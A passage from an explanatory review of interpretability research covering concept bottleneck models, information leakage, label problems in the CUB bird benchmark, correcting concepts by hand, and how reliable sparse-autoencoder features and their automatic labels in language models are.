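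Checking fidelity by retraining doesn't necessarily help. One established check is to hide everything except the selected features, train a new model on the result and measure its accuracy, but the new model can learn the same code. The check has to use a predictor that wasn't trained on the selector's choices, as EVAL-X does.

The researchers also built that rule into a new selection method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns only from randomly hidden inputs. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% using the pixels REAL-X chose. REAL-X picked the deciding feature every time in the artificial datasets, and two radiologists ranked its selections best on almost all of 50 chest x-rays. However, up to 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE.

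Even a selection that passes this check needs interpreting. In the height model, height in shoes and sole thickness together give the answer, so a selection showing both would rightly pass EVAL-X. The reader would still have to work out that the soles matter only because the measurement included them.

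## Do models that reason through named concepts use those concepts?

A photograph has no columns with names like "bone spurs" or "wing colour", so a developer who wants an image classifier to use readable features has to make the model compute them. A concept bottleneck model does this in two steps. One network, g, turns the image x into scores for a list of concepts that people have named. A second, usually much smaller network, f, predicts the target from those scores alone:

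ŷ = f(g(x))

For a knee x-ray, g might output scores that indicate a narrow joint space and a large bone spur, and f would turn these scores into a grade of arthritis. A radiologist can read the scores, overwrite one that looks wrong, and see how the grade changes.

The design ensures that f receives only the scores, but a score called "bone spurs" may also contain information about other things, and g may have computed it from something other than bone spurs.

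### Three ways to train the two networks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three training methods. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, while g separately learns to predict those labels. When the finished model is in use, f has to work with g's imperfect scores, which it never saw in training. In sequential training, the developer trains g first and then fits f to g's scores, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

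Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here L_Y is the error on the target for image i, L_C is the error on concept j, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. If λ is close to zero, the concept errors hardly count and the result is an ordinary network. If λ is very large, the result approaches sequential training.

The researchers tried all three methods on two tasks. The first was to predict a radiologist's arthritis grade from a knee x-ray, using ten clinical findings as concepts. The second was to name the species of a bird in a photograph, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the wing is red. The photographs came from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images of 200 species and the standard test for these models. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

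| Training method | Error on knee grades | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the standard network, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. On the bird task, joint training closed most of the gap with the standard network. The gap between training methods depends partly on the network used. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) used a different network and found independent training only 1.2 percentage points behind the best joint version.

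At face value, these figures mean that a model can reason through named concepts at little or no cost in accuracy.

### How a score can carry more than its name

A concept is usually either present or absent, but its score can take any value in between, and the extra precision can hold other information. Suppose there are four species, two with red wings and two without. A network might give "red wing" scores of 0.9 and 0.8 to the red-winged species and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but each species also has its own exact score, so f can use the score to identify the species.

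Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two ways to measure it. One, which they call concepts-task leakage, compares how much a score reveals about the target with how much the true concept reveals. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes it as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

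H(y) is the uncertainty about the target, and I is how much knowing the score ĉ, or the true concept c, reduces it. With four equally likely species, H(y) is 2 bits. The true answer to "red wing?" halves the possibilities, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while the unrounded score removes both bits. The leakage is therefore (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The other measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, to find scores that carry more information about each other than the true concepts do.

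Leakage can occur even if g never sees the target. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They trained g first, without the odd and even labels. They had also removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts was always no, and a model that used only those answers should have been right half the time. Theirs was right 69% of the time. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and f could use small differences of this kind to tell odd digits from even ones.

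Joint training makes the problem worse because it rewards g for passing on any information that helps predict the target. In another of their experiments, the target depended on three unrelated facts, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two facts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have been carrying information about the third fact.

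Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same on the knee x-rays. They trained models with a single concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, that predictor had an error of 0.80. The joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. The independent model's error was 0.79, much closer to what a model with only that concept's information would get.

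Rounding every score before passing it to f can remove unintended information, but a long list of rounded scores can still carry some in combination. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the target. Models with unrounded scores were highly accurate, and rounding brought their accuracy back down to about 50%. Mahinpei and colleagues found that information still got through when they used a long list of meaningless random concepts with rounded scores.

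A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both measures for four designs. The design with the lowest scores, close to zero on both, predicts the target from the image and not from its concepts.

### What the bird labels record

The bird benchmark also has a problem with its labels. For the original dataset, one crowd worker looked at each photograph and recorded which of 312 attributes were visible. Because these records were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even if its wings are out of view. The researchers also dropped rare attributes, which left 112.

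*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-level labels matched the original records on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the records that workers felt certain about raised this to about 84%. Some of the disagreement comes from parts hidden by the bird's pose, some from workers' mistakes, and some from real variation within a species, which the vote erases. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards share one set of labels although they look quite different.

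With species-level labels, each species has its own fixed pattern of 112 answers. A network can recognise the species by any means and then fill in the pattern, and f can turn the pattern back into the species. Such a network would match every concept label without checking the bird's wings or tail, whereas a network that reported exactly what the workers saw would match only about 82% of the labels.

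Koh and colleagues treated high concept accuracy as a sign that their bottleneck models' scores matched the real concepts. The models got about 97% of the concepts right, but on these labels, an accuracy far above 82% suggests that the models are inferring attributes from the species.

Independent training keeps f from exploiting small differences between scores, but it doesn't remove this problem, because f still learns to read the barcode and g still learns to produce it.

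### Where the bird models get their accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the visible attributes predict the species by training classifiers on the per-image records alone. They tried logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. That is far better than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, but about half the accuracy bottleneck models usually achieve.

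They treat 37.5% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling, because a single worker's records contain mistakes and a yes-or-no answer can't express a shade of brown. The audit's training set also had only about 24 photographs per species, and more data might have raised the figure. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

The model may gain the extra accuracy by bypassing the concept scores, or the scores themselves may contain information about the species that doesn't come from the attributes they name.

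A popular variant called a concept embedding model makes bypassing possible. It gives f an embedding (a list of numbers) for each concept, rather than a single number. The user sees a score for "red wing", but f receives the whole list. To test for a bypass, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the visible scores and compared its accuracy with the model's.

| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the concept scores |
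|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The embedding model trained on per-image labels was 15.3 points more accurate than its visible scores could explain. A probe on its embeddings reached 68.6%, so the embeddings contained the information missing from the scores. The ordinary bottleneck model had a much smaller gap, which Saralajew and colleagues note may only reflect the difference between training f along with g and fitting a probe afterwards.

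The ordinary model's scores must therefore contain most of the information it uses. With per-image labels, species predictions were correct 57.2% of the time using the scores and 37.5% using the true labels. Rounding the scores to yes or no lowered their accuracy to 52.1%. With species-level labels, rounding made almost no difference (68.5% instead of 69.0%), as expected if the scores form a barcode.

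Saralajew and colleagues next tried to find out how this information enters the scores. They built models that calculate each concept score from the single best-matching image patch, and varied the patch size. A model limited to a small square around the wing can't use the bird's overall look to score the wing's colour. All the models in the table learned from species-level labels, and a probe measured how well their concept scores identified the species.

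| What each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting the scores to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points. Training the 33-pixel model jointly with the species labels then raised its species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered its concept accuracy to 70.6%, so the scores matched the concepts they were meant to measure less closely.

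Part of the 29-point difference may come from losing legitimate evidence, since a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs across the body. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, which the researchers warn may have had other effects. They see the result as evidence about how species information gets in, not as an exact measure of how much gets in.

They also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. The comparison is loose, because the model that reached 43% learned from species-level labels, while the classifier that reached 37.5% learned from per-image labels. The 33-pixel model trained on per-image labels reached only 25.2%.

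### Whether the scores depend on the right body part

Even when a score comes from a small patch of the image, it may be the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that produced each score in the 33-pixel model and checked whether it lay near the body part in the concept's name. They counted only cases where the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted that the concept was present.

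| Body part in the concept | Patch near the part, species-level labels | Patch near the part, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model relied mostly on the bird's head, even for concepts about the body, wings or tail. The head is often enough to identify the species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so the model can often predict all the labels from the head. Labelling each image separately reduced this reliance, because birds with the same head can then have different labels for other parts. The model still did poorly on tail and leg concepts, perhaps because those parts are small.

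Earlier studies had suggested the same. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for concepts such as "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. In a similar test by Furby and colleagues, the most important point in the heatmap was typically about 100 pixels from the correct part, in images 299 pixels wide. But heatmap methods can be unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues thought theirs might be unsuited to the job.

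Blurring part of the photograph is a more direct test. If a score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it more than blurring somewhere else. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by an average of 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random place. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random blur.

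Yet the same blurs changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The blurred part clearly affected the prediction, but the score for that part barely changed. The two models' scores are on different scales, so their drops aren't directly comparable. Probabilities very close to 1 can also stay almost the same when the evidence behind them changes, which may partly explain the small drop. But Saralajew and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hiding the relevant part of the bird changed the accuracy of such models' concept predictions by at most 3.5 points, and hiding an irrelevant part had no larger effect.

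Training on concepts still seems to discourage some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. All robins might appear against the sky in training, for example. The standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds and the background doesn't predict it well. A bird's head predicts the species-level labels well whatever the background, so this test wouldn't reveal a model that relies on heads.

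### What named concepts cost in accuracy

The audit changes the meaning of the early results on birds. The joint model was only 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network, but its concept scores probably carried a great deal of information that the named attributes don't express. The small difference is the accuracy lost by training a network to output concept scores along the way, not by limiting a model to attributes that a person could see in the photograph and name.

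Nobody has a good estimate of that second loss of accuracy for the birds. Subtracting the concept-only classifiers' 37.5% from the standard network's 82.5% gives 45 points, which is surely too high because the records are noisy and the classifiers were given no images. Better labels might shrink the gap considerably. The loss is probably still well above 2.4 points, since even with help from heads, the 33-pixel model was about 40 points behind Koh and colleagues' standard network.

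The knee results are more reliable. Radiologists use the ten findings to decide the grade, so the findings nearly define the target. When Margeloiu and colleagues gave a predictor the true values of all ten, its error was 0.16, far below that of any model working from the x-ray. The independent model, which was the least prone to leakage, still matched the standard network. A model can therefore use named concepts with almost no loss of accuracy when people already define the target in terms of them. The loss could be much larger for a target like pain, since x-rays contain signs of it that the usual grade misses.

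There is less evidence from other datasets, but some of it looks similar. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained concept embedding models to tell benign from malignant breast lesions in ultrasound images. The concepts were descriptions of the lesion, such as its margin and orientation. On one set of images, the models predicted the concepts poorly but still had an AUC of about 0.97 for the diagnosis, which suggests that the diagnosis didn't depend mainly on getting the descriptions right. On another set, the AUC for the diagnosis was only about 0.72.

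Some newer methods let software propose the concepts, which avoids the need for human labels. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), these models still tend to be less accurate than black-box networks, which suggests that their concept lists leave out useful information. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that removing the concepts that contributed most to a prediction did more damage than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the final step uses the concept scores, but a score named "red wing" that actually tracks a bird's head would pass the same test. *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains its concept model to imitate a black box, warns that a faithful imitation may reproduce the black box's shortcuts without exposing them.

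### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. In practice, lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it is trained. An accurate model then needs some way to use information that the list leaves out.

He tested this with only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which also passed 500 unnamed numbers to f, was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the bottleneck model did.

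He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part, R, should contain everything the image X reveals about the target Y beyond the concepts C, which he writes as

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The information about each named concept should also stay in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. Otherwise, a user could correct "red wing" while the unnamed numbers passed to f still encoded a brown wing. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the target when all the concepts are set to their true values.

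With this term, the hybrid seemed to use the concepts much as an ordinary bottleneck model does. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

This result is striking, since the model had 500 other inputs. But large weights can mislead, as the sole thickness example showed, and 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The hybrid gained nearly 26 points from its unnamed inputs, so they must have determined the answer for many birds.

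Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the list of concepts is incomplete. The second point seems mistaken. A model without leakage may predict badly, but its predictions depend only on the listed concepts, so those concepts explain the predictions even if they can't explain the target. The choice between a full explanation of a worse prediction and a partial explanation of a better one depends on what the explanation is for. An official who must give every reason for a decision can't use the hybrid's 500 numbers, but a birdwatcher who wants the right species may not mind them.

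Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. They want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before attributing it to the concepts.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Defenders of leaky models often point out that users can still correct the concepts. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, correcting just two findings lowered the error on knee grades from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, though it took several to make a large difference. Independent models benefited most, because f had learned from true concept values. Correcting concepts slightly worsened a knee model whose joint training gave them very little weight (λ = 0.01).

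The bird results are optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because the "corrections" came from the species-level labels. Each one gave the model another part of the pattern of labels that identifies the species. A person looking at the photograph would sometimes give a different answer or make a mistake.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its models describe an image in words and then classify the description. Adding one concept typical of the correct class raised accuracy on the most frequently confused classes by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, such as from 60.6% to 72.8% on a collection of flowers. But choosing that concept required already knowing the correct class, which is what the model is meant to predict.

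Real users will also correct only some of the mistakes, which can make the final prediction worse when two errors cancel out. Suppose a model adds its scores for joint narrowing and bone spurs to get a severity of 3. The true values are 2 and 1, but the model predicts 1.5 for each, so its total is right by luck. A radiologist who corrects only the narrowing changes the total to 3.5. Correcting the bone spurs as well brings it back to 3.

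In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) used hybrid models and 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the average error was higher than before any correction. Also adding a penalty for every single correction that increases the error lowered that share to 51.4%.

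Those percentages make the harm look larger than it is, because even a tiny increase in the average error counts as harm. At the worst point, the models with only the first term had a loss 0.0054 higher than at the start, and the penalty cut the increase to 0.0004. The models named the right species about 78% of the time with or without the extra terms.

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, also proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions and corrections can still make it much worse, so the conditions are not a guarantee. He had not quite claimed that they were. His own paper says that they are necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, and that the behaviour of f also matters.

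A reduction in harm can also be misleading. Suppose that correcting a model's concepts lowers its total error by 10 points on some images and raises it by 2 on others, for a net gain of 8. A second model reacts half as strongly, so its error falls by 5 and rises by 1. It does half as much harm, but its net gain is only 4, and a model that ignored corrections entirely would avoid all the harm without any gain.

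Lai and colleagues found this pattern in their ultrasound models. They compared training that minimises the average error after corrections with training that minimises the worst case. Both kinds of model started from the same uncorrected predictions. Corrections did less harm to the worst-case models in all 21 comparisons, but the benefit fell by more than the harm did. They also repeated the training on the bird data with Verghese and colleagues' penalty. The penalty reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts, but the models' predicted probabilities were also worse for all 80. Almost all of that worsening was present before any corrections, so part of the apparent improvement came from comparing the corrected predictions with a poorer starting point.

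## How reliable are the labelled features found inside language models?

Developers of a concept bottleneck model start with a list of named concepts and train a network to fit them. Researchers who study language models usually do the reverse. They search a finished model's internal activity for features, then name what they find. The names are a post hoc explanation, so finding them doesn't change the model or reduce its accuracy. Accuracy is lost only when someone uses the features in place of the model's own activity, for instance to classify texts or change what the model writes. But the names can be wrong, and that misleads readers even if nobody uses the features this way.

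### From internal activity to a labelled feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers. A single number is rarely informative on its own, because it may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more features than there are numbers in the list, so the features have to overlap.

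A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe the standard design. If x is the list of numbers for one token, an encoder turns it into a much longer list f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction in which that feature moves the activity. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss such as

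‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so the network learns to describe each token with few of them, typically less than 1%.

In a small example of the trade-off, the activity is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains features A, B and C with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A at strength 1.2 plus B at strength 1.6 rebuilds the activity perfectly, and so does C alone at strength 2. With λ = 0.1, the first description has a loss of 0.28 and the second 0.20, so the penalty favours the single feature. Lowering C's strength to 1.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.1975, even though the reconstruction is then a little off.

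Typical dictionaries have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and the largest one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 34 million. People can't label that many by hand, so they use language models:

1. Software collects passages in which a feature is especially strong.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads them and writes a short label. If the feature responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". If it responds to "freind" and "adress", the label should mention spelling mistakes.
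3. Another language model, the scorer, sees the label and some new passages and predicts where the feature will be active.
4. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's real activity.

Kim and colleagues warn that language models both write and grade the labels, with no list of correct labels to check them against.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see what a dictionary misses, researchers can replace the model's activations x with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.92. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, so it may rise only slightly even when the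 model gets much worse at a rarely used skill.

Researchers who want to change one feature can avoid most of this loss of accuracy. They calculate the leftover, e = x − x̂, alter the chosen feature and add e back. The model runs normally apart from the intended change. But the leftover has no labels, and it may contain information that the model needs. It resembles the 500 unnamed numbers in the hybrid concept model, which the model used to identify birds but which did not appear in the explanation.

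A good reconstruction isn't evidence of good labels either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on image models and calculated several standard quality measures, including reconstruction error and sparsity. They also scored automatic labels with a method they had checked in a user study. The standard measures didn't correlate with one another or with the label scores. These results may not hold for text, but language researchers have relied on some of the same measures.

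### Classifying texts

If the features match real concepts, they should make it easier to learn a new classification from a few examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page. They recorded the activity of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, at the last token of each text. They then picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, directly on the recorded activity.

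The researchers then compared two toolkits. The first contained the five ordinary methods, and the second contained those five plus the sparse autoencoder. For each task, they used whichever method in the toolkit did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected the sparse autoencoder from the second toolkit on 14 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than with the first. Adding a method can reduce test performance if the method wins on the validation data by luck.

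The researchers expected the features to help more when learning was difficult, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, the features did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. Across eight sparse autoencoder designs released between late 2023 and the end of 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

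An earlier study reported a small advantage for these features on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of comparison could produce such a result. When both used only the last token, sparse autoencoders beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the sparse autoencoders could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, while the ordinary methods still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could use the whole text too.

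These tests undermine the argument that the features must be real because they are useful for classification, but they don't show that the features are false. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give only a mild advantage over a probe on the original activity. A linear probe can already combine the numbers in whatever proportions the task needs.

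### Detecting and steering a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a stricter test that started from the labels. It took 500 labels from the published dictionaries at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For each label, a language model wrote texts that contained the concept and texts that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The first task was to detect the concept, and methods that needed training texts were given 144.

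The second task was steering, which means changing the model's activity so that it writes about a concept. With a sparse autoencoder, this usually means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction d to the activity x, giving x + αd. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, answered the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant reply that never mentioned the concept scored 0.

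| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature picked by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature picked using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

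A very simple method called "difference in means" did better than the sparse autoencoder at both tasks. It averages the model's activity over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction.

The two bottom rows suggest that many of the detection failures came from the labels. A feature whose label named the concept ranked a text with the concept above one without it only about 70% of the time. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and searched the same dictionary for the feature that best separated the training texts, the figure rose to 92%. So the dictionary often contained a good detector with a different label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Even the better-chosen features only matched word counting, which did well partly because texts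 written by a language model have a telltale vocabulary.

Better feature selection didn't improve steering, and the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at making the model write about it, so a direction that works for detection may not work for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that these results underrate sparse autoencoders. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling the features, they got close to LoRA's steering performance on the same benchmark. This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain more useful directions than Wu and colleagues found. But prompting had scored well above LoRA, so sparse autoencoders still trail prompting, though by less than before. Using supervision also gives up part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which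 find their features without labelled examples.

### Texts that a feature misses

A label can omit a feature's limits because the explainer usually writes it from texts in which the feature was active, and never sees the texts the feature missed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" that almost perfectly detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

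In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on text similar to passages that activate them. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more like them, without telling it the feature's label. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million features for a small Gemma 2 model.

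Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. The language model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers mixed passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples and asked people to compare each one with the feature's usual examples, without saying which were real. People rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the usual examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

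Six per cent is probably an underestimate for the dictionary as a whole, because Tian and colleagues could test only features that were fairly common and stayed active when they shortened the surrounding text. In the largest dictionaries, these requirements excluded 79% of the sampled features. Among the features they could test, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million.

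Whether a gap between a feature and its label matters depends on how people use the feature. If a feature for harmful requests has a sensitivity of 0.5, a researcher can still use it to learn something about how the model handles some of those requests, but a company that used it as an alarm would miss about half of them.

One known cause of these gaps is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general feature should cover. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely because it is smaller when the total strength of the active features is lower. Suppose a text about mathematics produces the activity (1, 0), and a text about algebra, which is also about mathematics, produces (1, 1). A natural dictionary would have a "mathematics" feature with direction (1, 0) and an "algebra" feature with direction (0, 1). Both would be active on algebra texts, at a total strength of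 2. But an "algebra" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) can reproduce the same activity alone at a strength of 1.41, which leaves the "mathematics" feature inactive on algebra texts.

Someone who inspected only the texts that activate the "mathematics" feature would find nothing wrong with its label. The exception in this example at least has a name. Kim and colleagues describe a more awkward version, incoherent splitting, in which two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics with no recognisable boundary. Each feature looks sensible alone, so a reader has to compare the two to find the problem.

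### Labels that describe the wrong pattern

A feature can also respond to things its label doesn't mention. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on an open model, Llama 3.1. They used published dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other features gave less reassuring results.

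| Label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
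| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Over 96% of all tokens |

When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the first of these features in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature therefore influenced the model's use of the letters as well as responding to them, and only its label was wrong.

The scoring step can easily miss errors like this. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so the passages in which the feature is strongest may all be about coffee. The scorer might then get ten passages about coffee and ten random ones, none of which mentions a coffin. The label "references to coffee" would predict all 20 correctly. Adding passages about coffins would expose the mistake, but someone would have to suspect the problem first.

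Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and did not measure how often labels fail, so their table does not show that most labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying if people want to use the method for safety. To find more failures, Kim and colleagues suggest using their software, which compares labels from three explainers using three kinds of score and directs a person to the features on which these disagree. This should catch labels that only one explainer gets wrong, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it will work less well if all the explainers make the same mistake.

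### One label for many features

Even a correct label may be too general to identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features from two language models. Experts had labelled the features by hand, using only 235 different labels. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

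McCann expresses the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits missing. A reader who knows the label is about as uncertain which feature it describes as someone choosing at random among seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

These figures exaggerate the problem in some ways. The collection is mostly about grammar, and all 15 of its most common labels concern nouns, verbs, subjects or pronouns. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 different layers, and it isn't surprising that a model represents plurals in many of them. Adding the layer number to a label would often be enough to tell two features apart. But 46 of the 106 repeated labels each appeared in only one layer, so the layer number wouldn't help there. The experts' notes also recorded differences that the short labels left out, such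 as one "plural nouns" feature being active in algebra and another in scientific contexts.

Ronge and colleagues saw the same thing in a single layer, where five features had labels about coffee. For each label, they chose ten terms that fitted it especially well, such as "coffeehouse playlist" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. Three features in other layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different parts of a passage and changed the model's writing in different ways.

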